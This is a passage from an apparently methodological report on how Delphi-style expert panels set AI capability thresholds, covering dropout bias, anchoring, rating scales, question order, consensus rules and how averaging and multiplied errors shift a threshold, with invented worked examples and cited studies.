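Comparing averages can also miss the loss of dissenters. When the experts who answered 40, 40, 70 and 80 leave the invented panel, their average is 57.5 and the average of those who stay is 56.7. The comparison would show no bias, even though agreement has risen by 27 points. To find out whether dissenters leave, a researcher has to compare how far leavers and stayers were from the group's median. None of these three studies reports making that comparison.

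The panelists who left did differ from those who stayed in *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification for a Salutogenic Approach*. The 12 midwives who left after the first round had a lower opinion of the quality of care than those who stayed (2.25 against 2.79, p = 0.010). The remaining participants then reached consensus on 144 of 166 items. The midwives who left might have rated some items differently, but the researchers compared the groups' backgrounds, not their ratings. They compared several characteristics, which makes a chance finding more likely.

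On this evidence, dissenters don't generally leave health panels in large numbers. But these panelists were mostly judging what was important in their own work, and few stood to lose much from the result. An expert who thinks a panel is about to approve a dangerous AI model might leave in protest, or stay because so much depends on the decision.

Some groups can also lose more of their members than others. *Developing a Core Outcome Set for the Evaluation of Remote Patient Monitoring* kept 137 of its 171 participants, or 80%, including 56 of 58 patients but only 15 of 27 health care providers and 4 of 8 insurers. Patients' share of the participants rose from 34% to 41%, while providers' share fell from 16% to 11%. If an AI panel had similar losses and its facilitator pooled the answers, the groups that kept more of their members would gain influence over the result.

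### Inviting people back

Facilitators often exclude anyone who misses a round. In *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, Boel, Navarro-Compan and colleagues (2021) compared this practice with inviting everyone to every round. The 376 participants were patients and experts who were choosing what to measure in trials for a form of spinal arthritis. The researchers randomly assigned 187 of them to a group in which only those who had answered one round were invited to the next. They invited the other 189 to every round, even if they had missed one.

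In the final round, 61% of the people invited every time answered, compared with 46% of the other group. The published counts imply that 41 of the 116 final respondents in the group invited every time had missed at least one earlier round, so a rule that dropped anyone who missed a round would have excluded them. Both groups chose the same outcomes except for symptoms outside the joints and muscles. In the group invited every time, 73% called these symptoms critical, just above the 70% needed, compared with 61% in the other group.

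Boel and colleagues conclude that how people are invited doesn't seem to affect the result. The similarity is reassuring, but they didn't test the differences statistically, and one item out of 12 could matter a great deal on a list of abilities that should make an AI developer halt. Inviting people back also has a drawback, because someone who joins in the second or third round sees the group's scores before giving any answer. The facilitator could avoid this by asking latecomers for an estimate before showing them the feedback.

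### What the missing answers could change

Researchers often judge the risk of attrition bias by how many panelists drop out. *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities*, a Delphi study on elder abuse, calls the risk "fairly low" because 81% of the panel stayed between rounds. The protocol *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set* describes losses of up to 20% as generally acceptable. A facilitator can check such judgments by calculating what the result would have been if all the dropouts had agreed, and if none had.

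Suppose 79% of a panel completes all rounds, as in the 272-expert study, and 90% of those who stay agree on a threshold. Those who agree make up 0.79 × 0.90 = 71% of the original panel. Agreement across the whole panel would have been 71% if none of the people who left agreed, and 71% + 21% = 92% if all of them did. If consensus requires 75% agreement, a study could therefore report 90% agreement when the original panel would have fallen short.

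These are the worst cases. If 90% of the stayers agree, agreement in the whole panel falls below 75% only if fewer than about 19% of the leavers agree. A facilitator who has the leavers' earlier answers can judge whether so large a gap is plausible. Arithmetic alone can rule out a result below 75% only if the panel keeps at least 84% of its members.

The median has bounds too. In the opening example, the seven remaining experts answered 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90, which gives a median of 60. If the three missing answers were all very low, the median of all ten would be 55, and if they were all very high, it would be 75. Reporting only the 60 hides this 20-point range. The true median of the original ten was 55, at the bottom of the range.

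### Why AI panels are exposed

An AI panel may need several rounds of demanding estimates from people with little spare time. If the busiest panelists are the ones testing new models for a developer or a government, the panel loses recent knowledge when they drop out, even if they are only short of time. Hsu and Sandford (2007) warn in *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process* that qualified people may be scarce and Delphi panels small, so a poor response can threaten the validity of the results. A panel with two specialists in laboratory work on viruses loses half of that expertise when one leaves.

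A forecasting tournament on threats to humanity illustrates how dropout could affect an estimate of AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), especially about AI. Reportedly, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If a panel began with equal numbers of each and lost them at these rates, the experts' share would fall from 50% to 38%. This would lower the pooled estimate of risk and favour a laxer threshold.

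Dropouts who have changed jobs need particular care. *Time to subsequent therapy (TTST) as an endpoint in clinical studies* counted people who had changed careers as "sample-neutral" dropouts, meaning that their loss shouldn't distort the sample. That may be reasonable for nurses and doctors. But when an AI engineer resigns because her employer ignored a danger, her reason for leaving is closely related to her answer, and the panel will lose her if the facilitator writes only to her work address.

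Employers can also withdraw permission to take part. Suppose the experts who answered 80 and 90 work for a developer whose lawyers tell them to stop. The other eight have a mean and median of 50, and six of them are within 10 points of it, which is exactly 75%. The panel reports a consensus on a threshold five points stricter than its original median, after losing only 20% of its members. If the lawyers had instead stopped two employees who wanted a strict threshold, the median would have moved toward a looser one. A facilitator can reduce this risk by inviting experts in a personal capacity and by asking employers, before the first round, to let their staff finish.

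### What to publish about those who left

*The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, a comparison of surveys and Delphi studies, notes that researchers seldom report changes in a panel's membership openly. A panel that sets an AI threshold should publish:

- the number of people invited to each round and the number who answered, for each type of employer and field of expertise
- the last answers of those who left, next to the answers that those who stayed gave in the same round, with each group's distance from the median. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* describes a simple version, a plot of each participant's average first-round score by group and by whether they returned
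- the reasons people gave for leaving, with changes of employer and withdrawn permission counted separately
- the threshold and the level of agreement recalculated with the leavers' last answers included, and again with only the people who answered every round. The protocol *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* plans a similar check
- the highest and lowest agreement and median that the missing answers would allow

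If so few panelists drop out that they could be identified, the facilitator can give the full figures to an independent reviewer and publish only the recalculated results.

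## How first numbers, wording and rating scales steer the answers

Even if a well-chosen panel keeps all its members, a number in its questionnaire can shift the threshold it sets. Suppose the facilitator sends the ten invented experts a sample test report, only to show the format, in which an imaginary model scores 80. The score is not evidence about danger, but an expert who starts from it and adjusts downward may stop too soon and set the threshold too high. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

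A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average:

answer = (1 − a) × private judgement + a × anchor

The private judgement is what the expert would have answered without seeing the number, and a is the anchor's weight, between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.3, an expert whose private judgement is 30 answers 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 45, and one whose private judgement is 90 answers 87. The median rises from 55 to 62.5, so the threshold becomes less strict. The range of answers also shrinks from 60 points to 42, which makes the panel look more united. If the sample report had shown a score of 20, the median would have fallen to 44.5.

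A number from outside the group can pull every answer in the same direction, unlike the group's own median, which hardly changes when experts move only part of the way toward it.

The weight of 0.3 is invented, and real weights probably differ between people and questions. An expert with good evidence should be harder to sway than one who is guessing, and most people would ignore a number they found absurd. Experts setting AI thresholds can anchor on their own earlier answers, the group's figures, the numbers in the questions and rating scales, and thresholds that companies or governments have published.

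### The panelist's own earlier answer

Experts who anchor on their own earlier answers revise them too little, whether up or down. Suppose the ten experts learn between rounds that models do much better on the test with new tools, and each now privately thinks the threshold should be 20 points lower. The median should fall from 55 to 35. If each expert gives their old answer a weight of 0.3, the median falls only to 41, which is six points too lax.

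In *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), Meijering and Tobi randomly assigned experts in a working Delphi study to receive feedback with or without their own first ratings. Experts who didn't see their ratings changed their answers more often and seemed to move further toward the group's answers. But Meijering and Tobi found no difference in how much agreement rose.

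Reminding panelists of their earlier answers therefore seems to protect them from conformity as well as slow them down. Some of the extra changes among experts without reminders may also have been accidental, since people who can't see their earlier answer may not reproduce it. Lange, Kopkow and colleagues asked patients awaiting knee replacements to rate the same treatment goals twice within about two weeks, with no feedback in between (*Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, 2020). On a nine-point scale, the two ratings were identical only 68% of the time, though most of the changes were small. Accidental changes would not bring a panel much closer together, which might be why agreement rose no faster among the experts without reminders.

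Saeri and colleagues pre-filled their panelists' earlier answers, which goes further than a reminder. A panel that sets only one threshold, instead of making hundreds of entries, could ask each expert for a fresh estimate, then show the old one and ask the expert to explain any difference.

### How examiners respond to data

Judges who set pass marks for exams also have to choose a cutoff on a scale of ability, often in several rounds. Many use the Angoff method. As *Insights into the Angoff method* explains, each judge estimates, for every question, what proportion of minimally competent candidates would answer it correctly. Each judge's estimates are added up, and the average of these totals is the pass mark. Suppose one judge estimates 90%, 60% and 30% for a three-question test, a total of 1.8 correct answers, and another estimates 80%, 50% and 20%, a total of 1.5. The pass mark is then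 1.65 out of 3, or 55%.

Judges find these estimates difficult, so organisers often show them how real candidates performed and let them revise. Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores*, examined 18 panels for three medical licensing examinations. After the judges saw the data, their estimates generally drew closer together, and the pass marks changed significantly in every panel. In most panels, the change was large enough to meaningfully alter how many candidates would fail. Across pass-mark research, performance data have tended to lower the mark and discussion among judges to raise it.

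The judges may have learned something from the data, but judges also follow data that are wrong. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, ran two studies giving judges accurate data for some questions and manipulated data for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially for both sets of questions. A panel whose estimates converge after it sees data may therefore have converged on a mistake.

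Other judges' opinions can have a similar effect. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion without test results reduced the variance of judges' estimates but didn't bring them closer to candidates' actual performance. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* reports a related criticism that data or discussion can make a standard look reliable by removing real differences between judges.

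The pass mark can also depend on when the rounds stop. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes five rounds of judging for the Korean medical licensing examination. The pass mark fell from 217 correct answers out of 320 (67.8%) in the first round to 198 (61.9%) in the fifth, and the standard error shrank. The mark changed very little in the last two rounds. It ended close to the traditional 60%, but the figures don't show whether the traditional mark influenced the judges.

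An AI panel would face the same problem if the facilitator reported between rounds that the best current models score 70. Experts might move toward 70 even if the tests had been run badly. The scores could also measure the wrong thing, because they describe what a model did for the testers, while the panel has to think about what it could do for a determined attacker. Examination judges face a similar mismatch when they are given data on all candidates but have to think about the minimally competent ones.

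Seeing the models' scores also lets experts work out who a threshold would affect. An expert who learns that a threshold of 55 would stop every leading model may raise it to avoid that. The harm done by stopping the models may be a good reason for a regulator to accept more risk, but it isn't evidence that the models are less dangerous. A facilitator could collect estimates of danger before showing which models would cross the threshold.

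*Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) quotes the measurement specialist Jaeger, who wrote in 1989 that the right pass mark for an exam may exist only in the judges' minds. If so, data can change the pass mark without making it more or less correct. Danger thresholds also involve a value judgement, but they differ from pass marks because they depend on facts, such as how much a model that scores 55 would help an attacker. An anchor can make experts wrong about those facts.

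### The rating scale

When a panel rates a list of dangers instead of naming a number, the rating scale affects how many dangers make the final list. Lange and colleagues had 87 patients rate 19 goals of knee surgery on three different scales, in random order. They counted a goal as agreed if at least 75% of patients put it in the top category. In the first survey, 14 goals passed on the three-point scale, six on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale.

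The patients' answers varied with the rating scale, even though their views on surgery hadn't changed from one page to the next. For example, 84% called better physical function a "main goal" on the three-point scale, 64% called it "very important" on the five-point scale, and 91% rated it 7, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. The top category covered three of the nine numbers but only one of the five labels, and a patient who found "very important" slightly too strong could choose "somewhat important". The scales differed in both wording and length, so the study can't separate the two effects. It also involved patients answering a survey, not experts revising their views over several rounds.

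De Meyer, Kottner and colleagues compared two rating scales within a Delphi study, reported in *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (2019). They randomly assigned 57 participants to use either a nine-point or a three-point scale to rate 58 possible outcomes for trials on skin damage caused by incontinence. The nine-point group rated 24 outcomes as critical, and the three-point group rated 13 as critical. The researchers suggest using the nine-point scale to inform later discussion and the three-point scale for the final decision.

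If AI experts responded in the same way, a nine-point scale would make the rules stricter by putting more abilities on the list that requires a developer to halt, while a five-point scale with a strongly worded top category would make them laxer. There is no standard choice, since *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes the findings on scale design as unclear.

### The order and form of the questions

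Respondents can use earlier questions as a standard for judging later ones. In *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018) sent patients and health professionals a list of 68 outcomes of surgery for oesophageal cancer, of which 30 were clinical and 38 concerned quality of life. They randomly decided which type of outcome came first.

Patients typically rated 97% of the clinical outcomes as essential, whether these came first or last. But they rated 66% of the quality-of-life outcomes as essential when these came first and 89% when they followed the clinical ones, a difference of 24 percentage points (95% interval 10.5–40.8). Patients may have wanted to be consistent after calling nearly everything on the clinical list essential. Among professionals, the larger change was in the clinical outcomes, which they rated about 12 points higher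 when these came last.

The order also affected who answered. Before any reminder, 83% of the professionals whose questionnaire began with quality of life returned it, compared with 52% of those whose questionnaire began with clinical outcomes. The order also determined whether an outcome stayed on the list for 26% of the outcomes among patients and 29% among professionals. Chance must explain part of this, because the groups had only 31 to 59 members, but the effect on patients' ratings is too large to dismiss.

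Suppose a questionnaire asks first about AI help with making biological weapons and then about AI writing fraudulent emails. An expert who has just given several top ratings might give fraud another for consistency, making the list stricter, or might rate it low because it looks trivial next to a pandemic, making the list laxer. The trial on cancer surgery can't show which effect would be stronger in AI experts. A facilitator can avoid favouring either effect by giving each panelist the questions in a different random order, as Del Grande and Kaczorowski did in the second round of their study of heart care.

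In that study, the group that rated items from 1 to 7 and the group that ranked them chose the same top six priorities from a list of 41, in a slightly different order. The rating group's seventh priority was better collaboration with pharmacists, which didn't make the ranking group's final list of 16. The ranking group's seventh was practical help with changing one's lifestyle, which was missing from the rating group's list.

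The procedure explains part of the divergence. In the second round, the items were divided into nine themes, and people who ranked them had to put something at the bottom of each theme even if they thought everything in it was important, while people who rated them could give every item a 7. Because only 30 people were left at the end, some of the divergence may also be chance. Still, the result fits the expectation that the form of the question matters least for the clearest cases. An AI panel would probably put help with biological weapons near the top of any list, and the form of the question is more likely to determine how it judges borderline abilities.

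Ranking also produced fewer explanations. In the second round, seven of the 15 people who answered in the ranking group gave reasons for their answers, compared with 14 of 18 in the rating group. A panel that ranks AI dangers might therefore have fewer explanations to learn from in the next round.

Feedback doesn't necessarily remove the effect of how a question is asked. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, 15 judges set pass marks using the Angoff method and an alternative. The average pass mark was 40.5% with Angoff and 53.0% with the alternative. After the judges met to discuss their marks, the averages were 40.6% and 54.7%. Delphi panelists usually all answer the same question, so comparing their answers can't show how they would have answered a different one.

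### Where a catastrophe begins

The rating scale in the 272-expert study contained numbers, and at least one was based partly on thresholds that others had published. Saeri and colleagues raised the minimum for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot in which six experts completed the survey while thinking aloud. The experts considered the original figure too low compared with the rest of the scale. The researchers also cited the damage that some risks already cause every year and other work on global catastrophes, which tends to set the threshold at $100 billion or more.

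The change left a gap between the two levels. The lower one, "severe", still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to neither level. The researchers knew this but decided that another level would make the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

The gap could move an expert's answer across the 10% reference level that the study used to compare risks, even if the expert's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an expert considers only financial losses and sees a 20% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and a 5% chance of larger ones. With the original floor, the probability of catastrophe is 25%. With the new floor, it is 5% if the expert counts all the middle losses as severe, and 15% if the expert splits them evenly between severe and catastrophic.

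Some panelists used the scale's numbers in their arguments. One wrote that cost-effective safeguards against discrimination by AI couldn't keep deaths below 100 over five years and would struggle to keep losses under $20 billion a year. On the scale, "severe" begins at 100 deaths, and the minimum for catastrophe is $20 billion a year for five years. The panelist may have had independent reasons for both figures, but they more likely came from the scale.

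The number of levels on a scale can also anchor answers. Panelists had to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, and someone with no idea might put 20 on each. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance but gives this even split a weight of 0.3 would answer 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5%. With ten levels, the even split would put 10 points on each, and the same expert would answer 6.5%. The study used only one scale, so nobody can tell from it whether this happened.

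Saeri and colleagues did try to avoid anchoring elsewhere. They described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, might have influenced the answers without meaning much even to experts. As a result, panelists may have imagined different policies. They also chose a five-year horizon, partly because a shorter one might have tied experts too closely to what AI can do now.

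### Examples that become anchors

The cybersecurity workshop gave its experts a starting number, the 25% probability that criminals would succeed without AI. For the easiest exercise, six of the seven first estimates were between 25% and 35%. One was 25.5%, and for the next exercise another expert entered 25.1%. It's hard to see how anyone could estimate a criminal group's chances that precisely from scratch, so these two experts probably started at 25% and added a little.

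They had good reason to, since the question was how much AI would change the baseline. But the 25% was itself a forecast. If the true figure were 10%, an expert who thought a model would add 13 points should answer 23%, not 38%. Relying on the 38% answer, a regulator with a fixed risk threshold would set the capability threshold too strictly.

The choice of exercises could have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues picked five of the 40 exercises in Cybench because they involved attack more than defence, related to malware and covered a range of difficulty. They left out four harder ones, including one that had taken the fastest human team 24 hours. Some participants felt pulled to raise their estimate with each exercise. If the 24-hour exercise had come last, they might have saved their highest estimates for it and given lower ones to the five-and-a-half-hour exercise. That would move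 the capability threshold without any new evidence about the model.

The solving times anchored the experts' estimates as well as informing them. One expert thought the last exercise was harder than its time suggested, but wondered whether this was an overestimate and raised the estimate only a little. The time may have corrected a mistake or led the expert to discount a sound judgement. A facilitator could test how much the examples matter by giving experts different sets of exercises, with a few in common, and comparing their estimates for the shared ones.

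### Thresholds already in print

A number that experts already know can influence their answers even if the facilitator leaves it out of the questionnaire. Anyone qualified to judge a limit on perplexity will probably know that Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He didn't propose that range as the limit, but it is the most prominent number available. Suppose an expert privately favours a limit of 0.80 but gives 0.69 a weight of 0.3. The expert will then answer about 0.77, which is a laxer limit than 0.80 because lower perplexity means a more capable model.

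Whoever publishes a threshold first may therefore influence a panel without being on it. If a company published a threshold of 80 on the invented test, a weight of 0.3 would bring the median to 62.5. If it published 95 instead, the median would be 67. Every ten points of exaggeration would raise the median by three. A government or campaign group could lower the median by publishing a very strict threshold.

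A published threshold can be worth following, because a company that has tested its own models may know more than the panel and may have set its threshold accordingly. The panel should give the number more weight if the company has published its tests and reasoning. After panelists give their first estimates, the facilitator can also ask which existing thresholds they know and what they think of them. This won't remove the anchor, but readers can then see whether panelists who knew a number stayed close to it.

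### Why panels need some numbers

Some numbers are needed to define the question. If a questionnaire asks for the chance of a "catastrophe" without defining it, one expert may think of a bankrupt bank and another of human extinction. A figure such as one million deaths may influence the estimates, but it gives the experts a shared definition and lets others check later whether the event happened. It is better to keep the numbers that define the question and remove those that only illustrate it, such as the score of 80 in the sample report.

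The order in which experts state their own numbers may also reduce anchoring. The IDEA protocol normally asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then the best guess, so experts consider reasons for both a low and a high answer before choosing one. The cybersecurity workshop otherwise followed IDEA but recorded only one probability for each estimate. The order alone can't cancel an anchor that affects all three values. Suppose an expert's private range is 35 to 75, with a best guess of 55. If the expert gives a weight of 0.3 to an anchoring score of 80, the range becomes 48.5 to 76.5 and the best guess becomes 62.5. The range is now narrower as well as higher, so the expert looks more certain.

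A facilitator who suspects an anchor can measure it by showing half the participants one number and half another, chosen at random:

a = difference between the groups' average answers ÷ difference between the numbers shown

If one half sees 40, the other sees 80 and their averages differ by 12 points, the weight is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. A panel of ten is too small for this test, because with five people in each half and answers as spread out as in the example, chance alone would often produce a gap of eight points. With 50 in each half, chance would typically produce a gap of less than three points. The facilitator could therefore run the test beforehand on a larger group of AI researchers who aren't on the panel, although people who know less about the question may be easier to anchor.

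## How many answers become one threshold

After the last round, the facilitator has a list of answers, but the regulator needs one number. The facilitator must decide what counts as agreement and which average to report, and someone must decide how cautious to be where the experts are unsure. On the invented test, these decisions can move the threshold by 30 points or more without any expert changing an answer.

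### What counts as consensus

Researchers usually run Delphi panels to find consensus, but many never define it. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of panelists who agree, with a median cut-off of 75%. Researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had named a cut-off beforehand in only 42 of those. Seventy of the 100 studies stopped after a fixed number of rounds rather than when the panel reached consensus.

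Later summaries can make this record look better than it was. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which maps earlier reviews, reports that in a review of 100 studies, 88.9% of the authors defined consensus in advance. That figure matches 64 of the 72 studies in which Diamond and colleagues found a definition, so it leaves out the 28 that had none. With those included, the share falls to 64%. The map also lists a review that found 11 different statistical definitions of consensus and another in which cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100%. Even random answers on a five-point scale would put about 20% on each point.

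More recent practice is similar. Among the 287 health studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 81% used percentage agreement to define consensus, and the median cut-off was again 75%, with a range from 40% to 100%. In 61% of the studies, readers can't tell when the researchers chose their definition. In 35 studies, they can't tell which points on the rating scale counted as agreement. The review included only studies that defined consensus, so it can't show how often a definition is missing.

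The 75% figure describes what researchers have done, but some now treat it as a standard. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* adopted 75% because a review had found it to be the median. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a Norwegian protocol for studying full-time work in nursing, chose 80% as the most stringent of the usual figures. Neither paper cites the harm a mistaken consensus would cause, which a regulator setting an AI threshold would most need to consider.

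### Choosing the rule after seeing the answers

With so many definitions of consensus available, a facilitator can usually find one that the panel meets. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, argue that researchers who don't register their analysis in advance can search for consensus in this way and report it selectively. MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, cite that work to show that a study's conclusions can change dramatically with the measure of consensus. Of the 11 consensus studies they list from their own field, five have no reported stopping rule, yet the researchers in two of those five described the panel as having reached consensus or strong agreement.

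The ten invented experts show how easily this can happen. Their first-round answers were 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80 and 90, which fell well short of their consensus rule. But they would have reached consensus in that round under a rule that 70% of answers must be within 15 points of the median, or under a rule that the middle half of the answers may span at most 30 points. Either rule would look reasonable in a report, and a reader who saw only that rule wouldn't know that the panel had failed another.

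Even a published rule can leave room for choice. Saeri and colleagues' rule for agreement on ratings has two versions. Their main text requires over 60% of the answers to lie exactly on the median, while their supplement requires only over 50%. A panel with 55% of its answers on the median could therefore meet the supplement's version but not the main text's. Some chart captions in the supplement give only the rule's other condition, that 90% of the answers lie within one point of the median. That condition alone would count a panel split evenly over three neighbouring ratings as agreeing, which the researchers reject elsewhere in the supplement as too relaxed.

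If a panel's consensus could force a developer to halt a model, the developer and the regulator would have reason to prefer different rules for reaching that consensus.

### Consensus to halt or consensus to release

A consensus rule also needs a default for when the panel doesn't agree. Suppose a model scores 60. Seven of the ten experts named a threshold of 60 or lower, so 70% would hold the model back and 30% would release it. The developer may release it if the regulator needs 75% agreement to halt a model, but must hold it back if the regulator needs 75% agreement to allow a release.

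At least 75% of the experts would halt a model that scored 70 or more, and at least 75% would release one that scored below 40. For any other score, neither choice has 75% support, so the default applies. The same ten answers therefore produce a threshold of 70 if the default is to release the model and 40 if the default is to halt it.

A demanding consensus rule can therefore produce a lax threshold. If release is the default and the regulator raises the cut-off from 75% to 90% to be careful, the threshold rises from 70 to 80. The default matters more here than the cut-off, and Diamond and colleagues' median cut-off does not help a regulator choose a default.

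### Agreement and stable answers

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* separates three things that researchers often treat as one: whether panelists agree with a statement, whether they agree with each other, and whether their answers are stable from round to round. A study that uses the median as its test can find agreement with a statement even when panelists disagree with each other. If six experts rate a danger 7 on a nine-point scale and four rate it 1, the median is 7, which passes a common test for agreement with the statement.

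Agreement and stability also don't always occur together. If five experts answer 30 in every round and five answer 80, their answers are stable but they don't agree. The facilitator can stop there and report both positions, because another round is unlikely to help. If all the experts instead answer about 55 in one round and about 45 in the next, they agree both times but their answers haven't settled. If the facilitator stops after the first of those rounds because the panel has met its consensus rule, the threshold will be about ten points laxer than it would have been one round later.

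A steady median isn't enough to show stability. When the ten invented experts moved halfway to 55, the median didn't change, but the average expert moved by 7.5 points. The facilitator therefore has to track individual answers. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reports that researchers stopped because answers were stable in only 9% of the studies it reviewed. In 30% they stopped after a planned number of rounds, and in 46% they gave no clear reason. The review adds that researchers who remove an item once the panel agrees on it can't check whether the agreement would have lasted.

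The choice of measure also affects how much conformity can be mistaken for agreement. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) ran 1,000 simulations of a three-round panel, varying how readily its members followed the group. They scored how much each measure of consensus depended on this conformity, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Seven of the nine measures scored between 0.2 and 0.5. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, scored only 0.08, but it depended more than any other measure on the size of the panel (0.40). Because the experts were simulated, the scores can help show which measures to distrust, but they don't estimate conformity in real panels.

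### Which average to report

A facilitator can average a panel's answers even when the experts disagree. For the ten invented thresholds, the choice of average makes little difference. The mean is 57, the median is 55, and the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, is 54. The choice matters much more for small probabilities, where one expert's answer may be 60 times another's.

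Suppose eight of ten experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and two give it 60%. A regulator who won't accept a risk above 10% would act if they used the mean, 12.8%, but not if they used the median or the geometric mean. The table shows these results and how each average changes if one expert answers differently.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answer 1%, two answer 60% | 12.8% | 1% | 2.3% |
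| One of the two answers 1% instead of 60% | 6.9% | 1% | 1.5% |
| One of the eight answers one in a million instead of 1% | 12.7% | 1% | 0.9% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answers, so one worried expert can decide whether the panel's risk estimate is above or below 10%. The geometric mean is similarly sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero whatever the other nine experts think. It also treats an event and its opposite inconsistently. In the first row of the table, the geometric mean is 2.3% for a catastrophe and 82.6% for no catastrophe, which add up to only about 85%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities removes this inconsistency and gives a 2.7% chance of catastrophe.

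The right average depends on why the experts disagree, so a facilitator needs to read their reasons to choose well. If the regulator gives each expert an equal chance of being right, the mean follows from the rules of probability. A one-in-five chance that the true risk is 60% adds 12 percentage points to the mean, and ignoring it would be reckless. But if the two experts at 60% misread the question, as two members of the cybersecurity workshop did, the median is safer. The geometric mean makes most sense for quantities such as the number of attackers, where an expert may be as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low.

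Saeri and colleagues reported mean estimates, and for 18 of 24 risks the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10%. This doesn't imply that most experts put those risks at 10% or more. The mean for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, which is also what it would have been if half the panel had answered 0% and the other half 43%. The experts surely didn't split that way, but they did disagree sharply about catastrophe, so the medians may be well below the means.

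A regulator also can't work out from the means how likely it is that at least one catastrophe happens. Saeri and colleagues point out that they didn't assess this and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If 24 risks each have a 5% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 71% (1 − 0.95^24) if they are independent, but only 5% if all 24 describe the same event.

### How errors multiply in a risk model

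When a panel estimates the parts of a risk model, the analysts have to average the experts' answers and multiply the parts together, and the order affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year at $1 million each and another expects 100 at $10 million each. Their estimates of annual damage are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. If the analysts first average the number of attacks (55) and the damage per attack ($5.5 million), and then multiply, they get $302.5 million. They would underestimate the expected damage by 40% and might set too lax a threshold.

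*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind SaferAI's cybersecurity models, uses a single expert's values in each simulated run, with every expert equally likely to be chosen. The result is the mean of the experts' distributions, so a minority who expect enormous damage keep their full influence on the expected loss.

No method of averaging can correct an error that most of the experts make, and errors that seem trivial on a single factor can make the risk estimate badly wrong when a model multiplies many factors. If a model multiplies ten factors and the panel's estimate of each is 20% too high, the result is 6.2 times the true value (1.2^10). If each estimate is 20% too low, the result is about 11% of the true value (0.8^10).

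The effect of a wrong risk estimate on a capability threshold depends on how quickly danger grows with a model's test score. If danger doubles with every ten points, an estimate that is 6.2 times too high makes the threshold about 26 points too strict, and one that is 9.3 times too low makes it about 32 points too lax. These are extreme cases because they require every error to be in the same direction. If five factors are 20% too high and five are 20% too low, the estimate is only 18% too low. When each error is equally likely to go either way, the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.8.

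Analysts could use fewer factors, but each would then be harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues note that experts judging a broad step must keep many considerations in mind at once, whereas splitting the step up can leave out some of the ways an attack might succeed. Splitting five factors into ten helps only if the estimates improve enough. Halving the error on each factor would gain nothing if five errors of 20% in the same direction became ten errors of 10%, because the five multiply to a factor of 2.5 and the ten to 2.6.

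Some of the simplifications in SaferAI's method probably make its risk estimates too low. The models leave out attack routes that the researchers didn't list. They also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would presumably try if attacks became easier. For steps that succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, the researchers don't ask how much AI would help. The estimates could therefore miss an increase of up to 18% for one such step (from 85% to 100%) and up to 38% for two. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the first two simplifications and add that their method probably underestimates risk where rare attacks cause extreme damage. A regulator who used such a model without adding a margin would tend to set too lax a threshold.

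Reviewers can catch some errors before they compound. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 baseline probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test involved only one expert and one model, and an error of 20% might be harder to notice than a deliberate falsification.

### How cautious the threshold should be

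Even a perfect average isn't necessarily the best threshold, because the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. A threshold that is too strict leads the developer to add unneeded safeguards or delay a useful product, while one that is too lax leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. Suppose each point by which the threshold exceeds the score at which a model really becomes dangerous does nine times as much harm as each point by which it falls short.

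Now consider raising the threshold by one point. If the danger point is at or below the current threshold, this adds a cost of 9. If the danger point is higher, it saves a cost of 1. Raising the threshold is worthwhile until the two balance, which happens when the probability that the danger point lies below the threshold is 10%, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. In general:

best percentile = cost per point too strict ÷ (cost per point too strict + cost per point too lax)

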